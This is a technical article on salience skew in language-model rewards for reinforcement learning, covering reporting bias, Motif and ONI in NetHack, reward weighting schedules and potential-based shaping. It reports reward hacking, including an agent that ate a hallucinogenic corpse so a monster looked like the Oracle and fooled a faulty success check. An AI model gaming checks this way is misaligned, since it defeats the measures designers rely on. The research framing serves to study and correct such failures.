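# Correcting language-model rewards that overvalue dramatic or easily described behavior

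## Why language-model rewards overvalue dramatic events

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent observes the state of a task and picks an action, and the task returns a new state and a number, the reward. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one attempt at the task. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The designer specifies the desired behavior only through the reward, so a mistake in the reward becomes a mistake in what the agent learns to do.

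The safest reward, called the environment reward, comes from the actual state of the task, such as a game score or a check that a drawer is open. It is often sparse, meaning zero until the agent succeeds. All failed attempts then get the same reward, and even after a success the agent can't tell which actions caused it. Designers can write intermediate rewards by hand, but that takes expertise and a lot of labor.

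Language models are a cheaper source of rewards. A model, called the judge, reads a caption (a short text describing an event or state) and grades it with a number called the model score. A vision-language model can grade an image instead. Judges learn from text, which can bias their scores because people write more about dramatic subjects, such as wolves, than about routine ones, such as firewood. A reward has a salience skew if it systematically overvalues events that are dramatic or easy to describe and undervalues routine ones.

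### Ten turns with wolves and a fire

Suppose an agent controls a camper for ten turns. On each turn, the camper either fights a wolf or tends the fire. It survives the following night if it tended the fire at least four times, and dies otherwise. The environment reward is 1 for survival and 0 for death. A language-model judge reads a caption of each turn and gives 0.9 for fighting and 0.1 for tending. The judge's total reward is the undiscounted sum of these scores.

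An agent trained only on the model's scores will fight on all ten turns, collect 9.0 points and die. The highest-scoring episode in which it survives has six fights and four turns at the fire, worth 6 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.1 = 5.8. All 9.0 points of the fatal episode are false positive reward, meaning reward for behavior that did not achieve what the designer wanted. A camper that chose each action by coin toss would survive 83% of the time, because 848 of the 1,024 possible sequences include enough turns at the fire, but the trained agent never survives.

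The size of the gap hardly matters. Scores of 0.51 for a fight and 0.49 for a turn at the fire would still lead to ten fights and no turns at the fire, because each fight adds slightly more to the sum and the sum includes no reward for surviving.

### Four ways to get a reward from a model

*On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues, 2024) compared four methods. In the simplest, the direct score, researchers prompt a language model with a description of the task and have it rate progress from 0 to 5.

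Pairwise preference takes more steps. The judge sees two observations and says which shows more progress, or that neither does. After many such comparisons, a separate reward model r learns to reproduce the choices through the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(judge picks A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Training adjusts r to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, and r then serves as the agent's reward. The formula depends only on differences in r. The camper's scores differ by 0.8, which corresponds to a judge that picks the wolf caption over the fire caption 69% of the time. If the judge picked the wolf every time, the fitted gap would grow without limit unless the fitting procedure constrained it. Motif, an earlier system by Klissarov and others for the dungeon game NetHack, got its rewards from preferences of this kind.

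With embedding similarity, a model turns the observation and a description of the goal into vectors, and the reward is the cosine of the angle between them, so the model gives no verdict. With reward code, the language model writes a program that computes the reward from variables such as positions or counts. For the camper, one line that counts turns at the fire would be enough.

Klissarov and colleagues tried all four methods on hard web-page tasks, the word game Wordle, NetHack and simulated robot manipulation, without giving the agents any environment reward. Only the preference method worked in all four domains. Direct scores came close to it on the short web tasks but fell far behind in NetHack, and embedding similarity did worst overall. The success of reward code depended heavily on the model's inputs. Working from pixel images, GPT-4o wrote code that reached 79% success with an expert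 demonstration and 0% without one. Agents trained on preferences averaged 89.93 across the domains, against 86.3 for agents trained on human-designed rewards, though the judge for the robot tasks had extra training first.

That is a strong result for preferences, but it bears only indirectly on salience skew. The NetHack prompt included an instruction to prefer agents that raise the game score, "for instance by killing monsters", collecting gold or descending stairs. If the resulting reward favored combat, we couldn't tell whether the judge or the instruction was the cause. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) gives a similar summary of the comparison, in which preferences were the most effective method but the learned rewards were still noisy and sometimes encouraged unwanted behavior.

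Some evidence contradicts this pattern. In a small grid world with a key, a locked door and a goal, the preference-based reward picked out the moments when the agent took the key and opened the door, so such a reward can credit preparation. However, taking a key is a distinct event and a familiar one in descriptions of games, unlike feeding a fire for the fourth time.

### What people leave out of text

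The reason to expect a skew is reporting bias, the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. Gordon and Van Durme gave it this name in 2013 in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*. They questioned whether things people mention often also happen often, as researchers who extract knowledge from text commonly assumed.

Their counts came from about a trillion words of web text. "Murdered" appeared 2,843,529 times and "breathed" 725,034 times. Even together, "breathed", "inhaled" and "exhaled" appeared only about 1.9 million times. "Was late" appeared about fifteen times as often as "was on time". In the United States in 2006, motorcycles crashed once per 122,209 miles and airplanes once per 79.7 million miles, yet plane crashes appeared in the text more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes.

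Gordon and Van Durme trace this to two habits of communication. Speakers try to be informative, so they leave out what the listener already knows or can infer, such as that someone who paid for a book then owned it. Speakers also try to be interesting, and rarity alone does not make something interesting. A scratch on the left arm is rarer than many things people write about, but it is still not worth mentioning. Writers therefore tend to omit the routine steps of a task, which readers can take for granted and would find dull.

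### How much of the gap models inherit

A model could in principle correct for what text leaves out, since text contains much indirect evidence about ordinary life. *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?* (Shwartz and Choi, 2020) tested this on actions. It used published American statistics to estimate how often people do various things in a lifetime, then compared those estimates with the scores three models gave to the matching verbs. The models were more accurate than raw text counts on some routine actions, such as blinking and eating, and less accurate on others, including thinking and breathing. They exaggerated rare events such as dying even more than text does. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the real frequencies, which is larger when two distributions differ more, was 2.94 for text counts, 3.08 for RoBERTa, and 3.77 for both BERT and GPT-2.

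Shwartz and Choi also had models continue short stories. When a man in one story turned on a faucet, the largest GPT-2 model wrote one continuation in which water gushed from the sink and another in which the man's blood sprayed everywhere. These tests were small and used models from 2018 and 2019, but of the studies here they are the closest to the camper's problem, because they concern events.

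The bias can be measured more cleanly for color, because people can say what color things are. Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) point out in *The World of an Octopus* that "green banana" is 332% more frequent than "yellow banana" in Google Books. They asked crowdworkers how often each of 521 objects comes in each of 11 colors, then compared the answers with text counts and model predictions. On average, the models amplified the bias in the text by 5.23% for objects with one typical color and by 6.26% for objects with two to four. For objects that come in any color, such as shirts, they reduced it by a negligible 0.21%.

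All those models were small. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) repeated the test with much larger models in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* and got a different result. The table gives the share of objects for which each source named the color people chose most often.

| Source of the answer | All objects | Objects with one typical color |
|---|---|---|
| Text counts (Google Books) | 36.3% | 43.9% |
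| RoBERTa Large (335 million parameters) | 37.6% | 42.9% |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) | 36.1% | 40.4% |
| GPT-3 (about 175 billion) | 63.1% | 82.3% |
| PaLM (540 billion) | 64.9% | 80.8% |

The prompts for the two large models included five worked examples, while the small models got the best of ten phrasings for each object. As PaLM grew from 8 to 540 billion parameters, its answers drew closer to human judgment and slightly further from the text counts, so better memory for word pairs does not explain the gain. But without worked examples, the largest PaLM fell to 42.6%. The model had the knowledge, but how much of it appeared in the answers depended on the prompt. This matters for a language model used as a judge, because its prompt may contain nothing about the routine side of the task.

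*Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (Zhang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2022) extended the tests to shape, material and size. Training on images as well as text also brought models closer to the real distributions, but they still showed reporting bias. Larger models did no better, although every model in that study was far smaller than the ones that did well on color.

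Events remain harder for language models than colors. *Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022) tested whether models give a plausible sentence a higher probability than a matching implausible one. When the implausible sentence described something impossible (a laptop buys a teacher), five language models did so in 93 to 98% of pairs. When it described something merely unlikely (a boy tutors his nanny), they did so in 74 to 84%, compared with 95% for people. Larger models did better on the unlikely pairs but did not close the gap. Kauf and colleagues offer reporting bias as one possible explanation, since impossible events are almost absent from text while unlikely ones, which would include a wolf attack, are overrepresented.

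Current judges are far more capable than any model in these studies, and the color results suggest that many of the plain factual errors have shrunk, so we can't assume the 2020 numbers apply to a 2026 judge. But a model that knows how common an event is may still score its importance incorrectly.

### Where a skewed score can come from

Suppose the judge gives the wolf 0.9 and the fire 0.1. It may have learned this from stories of camping trips, which mention the wolf and leave out the firewood, and it may be poor at judging what keeps a camper alive. Klissarov and colleagues found related weaknesses when they asked language models to predict the next observation. Accuracy was 65% on the web tasks, 28% in Wordle and zero in NetHack. A judge can recognize a state that looks good and still fail to predict what follows from it.

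A caption can cause a scoring error even if the judge has complete knowledge of fires. For example, the caption "the camper drives off a wolf" doesn't mention a fire, so the judge has none to score. The NetHack prompt included a warning that a description might be empty, so the judge could receive some stretches of play with no text at all. Müller and Kudenko note that systems with text-only judges need a hand-made translation of the game or robot state into words, which is hard to get right. Using images removes this step, but the judge still has to recognize what they show. On one robot task, preference rewards produced only 15% success until Klissarov and colleagues gave the vision-language judge extra training on captioned images from the task. About 100 images were enough for a large improvement. Captions of single moments also omit history, so a description of turn seven alone can't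 show whether the camper has tended the fire three times or not at all.

Wording is a subtler part of the same problem. Kauf and colleagues compared the probabilities models gave to sentences with nearly the same meaning, such as one about a teacher buying a laptop and one about an instructor purchasing a computer. The probabilities for the two versions had a correlation of 0.27 to 0.56, compared with 0.90 for human plausibility ratings. Sentence probabilities are not the same as a judge's verdicts, but these results give reason to check whether a livelier verb alone changes the score.

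Even a judge with the right knowledge and a complete caption may still weigh the events badly. It might output, when prompted, that the fire decides who survives, yet still score the fight higher. Informativeness bias, a tendency to favor whichever text carries more information, would have this effect, as would a prompt that names killing monsters as a sign of progress. Better captions would not correct this weighting, but they are still needed because even a better judge cannot score a fire that the caption omits.

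Evidence on weighing is easy to overstate. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, none of them a current leading model, on four families of cognitive bias. The behavioral test for the family called "Information Processing & Salience" measured whether a model's choice between two items changed with the order of presentation, which it did in 30%, 56% and 66% of cases respectively. *CogBias* lists the availability heuristic, the human habit of judging an event likely because examples come easily to mind, among the biases its benchmark does not cover.

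A separate experiment on the models' internal activations did use prompts about vivid events. One prompt included the observation that vivid events often feel more frequent than they are, and the other included a warning that ease of recall is not a reliable guide to frequency. A simple classifier could tell from the activations which prompt a model had received, with 98.2% accuracy for this family of prompts. This suggests that the warning affects the models' activations, but it doesn't show whether the models overrate vivid events without it.

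The order effect matters for pairwise judges, but it does not favor wolves. If a judge sometimes picks whichever caption comes first, and the order is random, the errors are equally likely to favor either caption and pull the fitted scores closer together. Salience skew consistently favors the more salient caption, so more comparisons will not average it out.

None of the studies above trained an agent and measured salience skew in its reward, so direct evidence of the skew is limited. Reporting bias in text is well documented, and several studies show that models inherit part of it and that small models amplify it. It is reasonable to infer that a reward from such a model would undervalue routine work. The 0.9 and 0.1 in the camper example are invented numbers.

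A proper measurement would compare the model's score for an action with the action's value, which is the total environment reward the agent can expect afterward. For the coin-tossing camper, tending the fire on the first turn gives a 91% chance of survival and fighting the wolf gives 75%. Tending the fire is better by 16 percentage points, but the judge scores fighting 0.8 higher. Klissarov and colleagues made this kind of comparison in Wordle, using a near-optimal policy to estimate the values, and found an almost perfect correlation with the preference-based reward. However, Wordle has no dramatic events. The same comparison in a task with both dramatic and routine steps, matched for how much they add to the chance of success, would show whether the skew exists and how large it is.

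## Adding the model's score to the environment's reward

The simplest remedy is to stop relying on the model score alone. The agent keeps the environment reward, and the model score fills in the many steps on which that reward is zero. For a trajectory τ, let M(τ) be the sum of the model's scores and E(τ) the total environment reward. Training then aims for the highest expected value of

M(τ) + w · E(τ)

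where w is a weight that the designer picks. *MARVL* (2026), a paper on robot manipulation, describes the same sum in several recent methods that use vision-language models, but with the weight on the other term: the task reward plus ρ times the model score. Multiplying a whole reward by a positive number doesn't change which policy is best, so the two forms are equivalent, with ρ = 1/w.

### How large the weight must be

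Suppose the environment reward ranks a good trajectory G above a bad one B. The sum ranks them the same way only if

M(G) + w · E(G) > M(B) + w · E(B)

which rearranges to

w > (M(B) − M(G)) / (E(G) − E(B))

The numerator is the model score the agent gains by choosing the bad trajectory, and the denominator is the environment reward it gives up. If the model also scores G higher, any positive weight works. Otherwise, the environment term has to exceed the largest gain the agent can get from the skewed scores. The inequality also holds for policies, with expected totals replacing single-trajectory totals.

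The camper's best fatal trajectory is ten fights, worth 9.0. Its best surviving trajectory has six fights and four turns at the fire, worth 5.8 + w. Surviving therefore scores higher only if w is above 3.2, the total lost by spending four turns at the fire at 0.8 points each. The best plan changes abruptly, from fighting ten times and dying at w = 3.1 to tending the fire exactly four times at w = 3.3. A fifth turn at the fire would lower the total by another 0.8, so the best plan leaves no margin for problems such as wet wood.

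The gap between the two scores hardly mattered when the agent had only the model's score, but once the environment's reward is added, the gap determines how large the weight must be. With scores of 0.51 and 0.49, any weight above 0.08 is enough.

The weight w has to be higher, above 8.0, if every surviving trajectory must outrank every fatal one, because a cautious camper that tends the fire on all ten turns collects only 1.0 from the model. The required weight also depends on the agent's memory. A camper that can't tell how often it has tended the fire might decide by coin toss on each turn. It then expects 5.0 points from the model and survives 83% of the time, so 5.0 + 0.83w must exceed 9.0, which requires w above 4.8. No other fixed odds lower that threshold noticeably.

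A longer trip also needs a larger weight. If the camper had a hundred turns and needed to spend forty at the fire, w would have to exceed 32. If tending the fire only raised the chance of survival from 50% to 70%, even the ten-turn trip would need a weight above 3.2 / 0.2 = 16. The designer can't look up a safe weight, because it depends on the highest total model score any bad policy could collect, and for a real judge nobody knows that in advance.

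*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) presents a small example of how badly this can go. An ordinary state gives a reward of 0, an instrumental goal (useful only as a step toward something else) gives −1, and a terminal goal gives a large positive reward. But after reaching the terminal goal, the agent has to spend a very long time back in the ordinary state. If the designer's reward includes even a little of the instrumental goal's value as a stepping stone, the agent can earn more by staying at the instrumental goal, because a small reward at every step can add up to more than a large reward that comes rarely.

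A very large w would be fine for the camper, since even random play usually survives. But in a task where random play never succeeds, the environment term is zero whatever its weight, so the model score alone determines what the agent learns first. Once the agent does succeed, a very large w makes the model's guidance negligible. The weight has to be high enough to outweigh the model score's skew but low enough for the score to still matter.

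### How Motif builds its reward

In *Motif* (2023), Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues added the model's score to the environment's reward in NetHack, a year before Klissarov's comparison of four reward methods. NetHack generates a new dungeon for each game, and the player explores it, fights monsters and collects items, often over many thousands of turns.

Motif needs captions, which it gets from the short messages NetHack prints about events such as a kill, a find or a bump into a wall. Only about 10 to 20% of screens have one. To collect messages, Klissarov and colleagues trained a standard agent on the game score for a billion steps, saved 100 games after every 100 million steps, and repeated this with ten random seeds. They drew 500,000 pairs from roughly ten million observations.

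The judge was the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, a language model from Meta. For each pair of messages, it was prompted to describe what it knew about NetHack and analyze both messages before giving its preference. In one printed example, the judge compared "There is a staircase up here. You see here an orcish helm." with "It's solid stone." It chose the first message because a staircase suggests a way deeper into the dungeon. The choice may still be right, but the stated reason is wrong because that staircase leads up. The chosen message also mentions more things than the other.

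Klissarov and colleagues fitted the reward model with the Bradley–Terry formula, using only the message text as input and counting a verdict of "neither" as half a vote for each side. Before using the model's output as a reward, they rescaled it to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, set every value below the median to zero, and divided the rest by the cube of the number of times the message had already appeared in that game.

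The cutoff at the median removes noise, but it can also increase a skew. If the camper's turn at the fire fell below the median, its score would drop from 0.1 to 0 while the fight's score stayed at 0.9. Each turn at the fire would then score 0.9 less than the fight, and the environment reward would need a weight above 3.6.

In the last step, the agent trained on a weighted sum of the model's score and the environment's reward. The model's score had a coefficient of 0.1 in every task. The environment's reward had a coefficient of 0.1 when it was the game score and 10 in tasks that gave a reward only for reaching a goal.

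### Which messages the judge liked

After training, Klissarov and colleagues ranked messages by reward and printed examples from the top and the bottom. The list of preferred messages begins with "The door opens.", "With great effort you move the boulder.", "You descend the stairs." and "You find a hidden door." The first message about a kill is fifth, and 6 of the 21 messages describe a kill or a blow. The list also includes "It's a wall.", which is hard to explain except as noise.

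This case is milder than that of the camper's judge, because opening a door is not dramatic and often does lead to progress. Klissarov and colleagues call such rewards anticipatory, because they reward an event that is likely to lead to progress, and compare them to a value function (an estimate of the total future reward from a state). *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* warns about mixing reward and value in this way. Dividing by repeat counts limits the danger, since an agent can't rely on opening the same door repeatedly for reward.

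The lowest-scoring messages include "Unknown command 'M'.", "Thump!", two about kicking a pet (a kitten and a little dog), and "Everything looks SO boring now." Two prompts to eat a corpse score high, while "This orange is delicious! You feel weak now." scores low. Eating is NetHack's closest match to tending a fire, so these two lists of examples can't show whether the judge undervalued upkeep.

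Klissarov and colleagues also noticed a general bias toward longer messages and warned that it might lower the quality of the reward, but they did not measure it. This is one of the few direct observations of a judge favoring events that come with more text, and eventful turns usually produce longer messages than quiet ones.

### What the combined reward achieved

On the score task, the agent's goal was a high game score. An agent trained only on Motif's model score achieved a higher game score than one trained on the game score, and an agent trained on both achieved the highest.

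The agent trained on the game score rushed down into the dungeon, where the monsters are stronger. The agent trained on the model score killed more monsters, gained more experience levels and lived longer. The agent trained on both rewards used its fighting skill to go deeper and collect more gold, but died sooner. Fighting is part of staying alive in NetHack, so a judge that overvalued combat would do less damage there than on the camping trip. The good results are therefore weak evidence that the judge had no skew.

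The other tasks gave 50 points for reaching a goal and nothing otherwise. When the goal was the second dungeon level, Motif learned faster than Random Network Distillation, a standard method that rewards novelty, but ended with a lower success rate. For the third and fourth levels, agents trained on the environment's reward alone, or with that novelty bonus, never succeeded. Motif made real progress with the model's score alone, and more when the environment's reward was added to it.

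Klissarov and colleagues then varied the coefficient on the environment's reward in the score task. The agent did best when this coefficient was about 0.1, the same as the model's. As they raised it, performance fell until the agent scored no better than one without a judge. The ranking condition gives only a lower bound on w, and this experiment shows that setting w far above that bound hurts performance.

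Motif still performed well on the score task without the prompt's sentence about monsters, gold and stairs, though clearly less well than with it, so the judge's existing knowledge covered much of the goal. Replacing that sentence with an instruction to prefer combat raised kills by 150% over the prompt with no hints, but the resulting reward also began to favor attacking the player's own pet.

Such inference needs a recognizable goal. *What Is Worth Representing?* (2026) tested Motif with the 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 as a judge that did not know the task. The reward model predicted held-out preferences with 50.2% accuracy, which is about chance, so its score cannot guide the agent at any value of w.

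### The agent that hallucinated its goal

The hardest sparse task was finding the Oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down in one branch of the dungeon. No earlier method had made meaningful progress on it without human demonstrations. With the combined reward, Motif succeeded about 30% of the time, but when Klissarov and colleagues watched the games, they saw that the agent almost never left the first level.

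The agent had found another way to trigger the reward. It survived for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen, then killed it and ate the corpse. In NetHack, a hallucinating character sees monsters as other creatures. The agent then approached a monster and refrained from attacking it, even when the monster attacked first. If the agent lived long enough and the hallucination lasted, the monster eventually looked like the Oracle. The environment's success check tested only whether a nearby character appeared to be the Oracle, so the agent received the reward.

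An agent trained only on the environment reward never discovered this exploit. Adding the model's score taught the agent to fight and survive, and those skills let it reach the faulty check. Klissarov and colleagues use the term "misalignment by composition" for cases where two rewards each lead to acceptable behavior, but optimizing their sum leads to unacceptable behavior. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes the episode among 26 cases of AI systems finding unexpected solutions. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) makes the general point that each added reward component is something else the policy can exploit.

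The environment reward already had enough weight. Finding the Oracle was worth 50 × 10 = 500, while a message one standard deviation above average was worth 0.1, so one success was worth as much as 5,000 such messages, at least before discounting. The environment reward dominated the sum, as the ranking condition requires, but that condition assumes the environment reward is correct. Here it produced a false positive, and giving it a larger weight would only have made the hallucination more attractive.

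A corrected version of the task, called oracle-sober, counted success only if the agent stood by the Oracle without hallucinating. Motif still solved this version with the combined reward, though its success rate was lower. With the model's score alone, it did only slightly better than the other methods.

Changing the prompt also helped, which is more worrying. Klissarov and colleagues wrote a second prompt with nearly the same meaning, which called the texts "messages" instead of "descriptions", asked the judge to comment on its uncertainty, and asked which message was more likely to show improvement toward the goal. With this prompt, the agent learned to go down and look for the Oracle even under the original, faulty check. The two prompts gave about the same results on the score task. Nobody could have predicted from the wording which prompt would lead to the hallucinogen, and a designer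 who looked only at success rates would not have noticed that one did.

Even without a bug, the environment reward can be a worse guide than the model's score. Each NetHack player starts with a pet that helps in fights. The game score creates a strong reason to kill it, since killing it earns points and stops it from making kills that would have earned the player points. Agents trained on the game score killed their pet 99.4% of the time. Agents trained on Motif's model score did so 33.4% of the time, with a spread of 25 percentage points between runs, and still collected more points. They had less to gain from hurting the pet, though they probably received no penalty for it, because the median cutoff turned low scores into zeros.

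If the designer wants the pet alive, the judge is right here and the game score is wrong, and a larger w moves the agent toward the game score.

### Labelling the agent's own experience

Motif collects all of its judge's preferences before the final agent starts to learn. This requires a varied collection of messages, which Motif got by first training agents on the game score for a billion steps, even for tasks that were supposed to have almost no reward. *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (Zheng, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) removes this requirement with a system called ONI. While the agent plays, a separate server running an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model labels captions the agent encounters, and the reward updates as labels arrive, without pausing the game. In a typical run of two billion steps, which took about 20 hours, the judge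 labelled about 810,000 captions, and it usually processed at most 0.04% of all observations.

Zheng and colleagues compared three ways to turn labels into rewards. In the retrieval version, the judge marks a caption as helpful (1) or unhelpful (0), and a table stores the answer. Captions without a label get 0. The classification version trains a small model on the same labels, so it can score captions the judge hasn't labeled. The ranking version uses pairwise preferences, as Motif does.

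The classification version matched Motif on every task except the Oracle, where it still did well. Zheng and colleagues kept the faulty success check, so success on that task does not mean their agents walked to the Oracle. The ranking version can express degrees of merit, but it brought no clear gain. Retrieval came close to classification but performed much worse when the researchers kept only 1% of the labels, while classification still performed well.

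Labelling during training changes which captions the judge receives. If an agent starts spending time at a campfire, the judge will receive campfire captions even if an earlier collection had none. But labelling during training doesn't change how the judge weighs captions. ONI's prompt makes one kind of skew explicit by reserving the label 1 for "extremely helpful" messages and assigning 0 to unhelpful, neutral or lukewarm ones. Its examples of helpful messages are a kill that brings a new experience level, the sound of someone counting money, and a find of five gold pieces, while a message about a closed door gets 0.

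These labels reduce the skew among high-scoring events, since a spectacular event earns no more than a modestly useful one, but they can increase it among low-scoring ones. A judge with this prompt would quite possibly give 1 to the camper's fight and 0 to the turn at the fire. Ten fights would then be worth 10 and the best surviving trajectory 6 + w, so the weight w would have to exceed 4.0 for the surviving trajectory to score higher. The judge also labels each caption only once, and the table stores that label, so a wrong label is permanent.

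For the ranking version, Zheng and colleagues also tried removing duplicate captions before sampling pairs for the judge. This left about 70,000 distinct captions, and the agent failed to learn, though it did learn when they kept the duplicates. They think the reward model had too few examples to estimate the value of the blank caption, which was by far one of the most common but, without duplicates, appeared in the judge's pairs as rarely as any other. The training data has to reflect, at least in part, how often each caption occurs, or the reward becomes unreliable on the uneventful steps where the agent spends most of its time.

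The best weight for the model's score differed by task. The retrieval and classification versions did better with a larger weight when the environment's reward was sparse, and with a smaller one on the score task, where the environment already gave frequent feedback.

### Weights that change during training

The agent needs the model's score most at the start of training. Once the agent succeeds regularly, the environment's reward can guide learning, and the model's score mainly adds errors. A fixed weight on the score can't adjust to this, so much of the work from 2025 and 2026 changes the weight during training.

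Simply adding a poor model score to a correct environment reward can cancel the benefit of that reward. *LaGEA* (Chowdhury, Mazumder and colleagues, 2025) reports results on ten simulated robot tasks with fixed goals. An agent trained on the task reward alone succeeded 37% of the time on average. Adding scores from LIV, a pretrained model that measures how well an image matches a goal, lowered this to 28%. For opening a door, success fell from 50% to zero. Similarity scores like these also did worst in the 2024 comparison, but nothing suggests that a preference for dramatic behavior caused the drop here.

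Chowdhury and colleagues tie the weight on the model score to the agent's success:

ρ = ρ_min + (ρ_max − ρ_min)(1 − P)

P measures progress, from 0 to 1. It is the larger of two quantities: a running average of the success rate, and the square of the fraction of recent steps on which the model detected movement toward the goal. The weight is near ρ_max while the agent fails and shrinks toward ρ_min as it improves. The model score counts only on steps where the task reward indicates failure. With this schedule and several other changes, the average success rate was 80%, compared with 76% for FuRL, the method the system builds on. With goals in random positions, the rates were 70.4% and 64.6%. On a subset of tasks, removing the schedule or either of the two kinds of model score it controls substantially lowered the success rate. The system also rewards changes in the score instead of the score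 itself, as potential-based shaping does, so the improvement over FuRL can't be attributed to the schedule alone.

Whether a success-based schedule works for the camper could depend on how the camper behaves when training starts. With a survival reward of 1, the model score's weight ρ has to be below 1/3.2, or about 0.31. A camper that begins with coin tosses survives 83% of the time, so P is high and ρ can quickly fall below that limit. A camper that begins as a habitual fighter never survives, so its success average stays at zero and ρ stays at its maximum unless the other measure of progress rises. If that maximum is above 0.31, the skewed score keeps the camper fighting and failing, which in turn keeps ρ high.

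A schedule based on time avoids this trap. *SophiaVL-R1* (2025) trains a model to reason about images, using one reward for correct answers and a second from a judge that rates the reasoning. The weight of the second reward shrinks as training proceeds, whatever the results. Compared with the model before training, a linear decline raised accuracy from 67.5 to 70.2 on the mathematics benchmark MathVista and from 83.3 to 84.1 on the general benchmark MMBench. An exponential decline did slightly better. This shows that the shape of the decline matters little, but not how a constant weight would have done. For the camper, time-based decay eventually makes survival the best plan, but by then the agent may have stopped trying the fire.

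Another approach learns the weight from data. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, train a small network to give each state its own weight, between 0.1 and 2, so that the weighted bonus correlates with the environment reward that follows. Their bonus rewards curiosity and involves no language model, but the same procedure could be applied to a judge's score.

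They tested the method on five grid worlds with keys, doors and sparse rewards. In four of them, the learned weights gave faster early learning and less variation between runs than fixed ones. They tracked the weights in two of those four, where the weights fell toward the minimum as the policy improved. The exception was a large empty room where the agent earned nothing until it happened on the goal. Almost every return was zero, so there was nothing to correlate with, and the weights stayed where they started. The always-fighting camper has the same problem. Since the weight can't go below 0.1, the method can shrink a misleading score but can't reverse it.

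Language models can also set the weights themselves, with mixed results. In *Automated Hybrid Reward Scheduling via Large Language Models for Robotic Skill Learning* (2025), a language model chooses among formulas that reweight the parts of a robot's reward during training. On a task where a four-legged robot crosses rough terrain, this method scored 23.64, compared with 22.61 for formulas picked at random. On most tasks it also beat a version in which the model wrote the weights directly. *MLREF* (2026) found that weights from the language model alone were inconsistent between rounds, and combines them with the measured correlation between each part of the reward and the agent's performance. This correction matters here because a model that overrates the wolf when scoring might well overrate it again when setting weights.

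Some methods replace the sum with a gate. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) tests a reward in which an automatic checker first decides whether a language model's answer followed the instructions. The answer earns a bonus for quality only if the checker's reward is positive and the judge's score is above average. Applied to whole camping trips, such a gate would solve the ranking problem, because a fatal trip would earn nothing however many wolves the camper fought, and any positive reward for survival would rank above it. However, the judge's score would not help the agent learn until the agent first succeeded.

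In that paper, the gated judge reward did worse than the judge-free method under study on 10 of 11 measures for one model and 7 of 11 for another. It generally did better on response quality, but the researchers measured quality with the same prompt that produced the reward.

*Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) uses a softer gate, which multiplies the model's bonus by a confidence value between 0 and 1. This makes sense for a judge that errs when it is unsure, but salience skew is a different kind of error. A judge that always picks the wolf over the fire would probably look very confident, so the gate would barely change its bonus.

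## Rewarding changes in the model's score instead of the score itself

A safe weight on the environment's reward is hard to find because every extra fight adds another 0.9 from the model's score. Potential-based shaping instead rewards changes in the score. The agent gains reward when the score rises and loses reward when it falls, so a camper that keeps fighting after its first fight earns nothing more.

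Let the potential Φ(s) be the model's score for state s. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the environment's reward plus a shaping reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this addition leaves the best policies unchanged, however wrong the scores are.

### Why the shaping rewards cancel

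Suppose an attempt passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ. The discounted total of its shaping rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)]

Each state between the first and the last appears twice with opposite signs. For example, entering s₁ adds γΦ(s₁) and leaving it subtracts γΦ(s₁). Only the two ends remain:

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

If the potential of the final state is zero, every attempt from the same start has the same shaping total, −Φ(s₀), which the agent cannot influence. This shifts every policy's expected total by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. A task that never ends doesn't need this condition if γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, because γⁿΦ(sₙ) then shrinks toward zero.

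Ng and colleagues also showed that no other form of added reward gives this guarantee without assumptions about the task. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) proves that potential-based shaping is still the only form that gives the guarantee even when it only has to cover a much smaller set of possible task dynamics.

In the camper example, if the state includes the last thing the camper did, the potential is 0.9 after a fight, 0.1 after a turn at the fire, and 0 at the start and after the night. With γ = 1, the two trips compare as follows.

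| Step | Ten fights | Six fights, then four turns at the fire |
|---|---|---|
| First fight | +0.9 | +0.9 |
| Later fights | 0 | 0 |
| Switch to the fire | none | −0.8 |
| Later turns at the fire | none | 0 |
| End of the night | −0.9 | −0.1 |
| Shaping total | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted environment reward | 0 | w |

Survival wins at any positive weight, whereas adding the scores directly required w above 3.2. The same holds for the hundred-turn trip and for the camper that can't remember how often it has tended the fire.

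### Where the cancellation breaks

It is easy to forget to set the final state's potential to zero, since a judge can score that state like any other. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two possible endings. The first has an environment reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The second has no reward and a potential of 1,000. With shaping and a discount factor of γ, the endings are worth 100 + 10γ and 1,000γ, so the agent prefers the second whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

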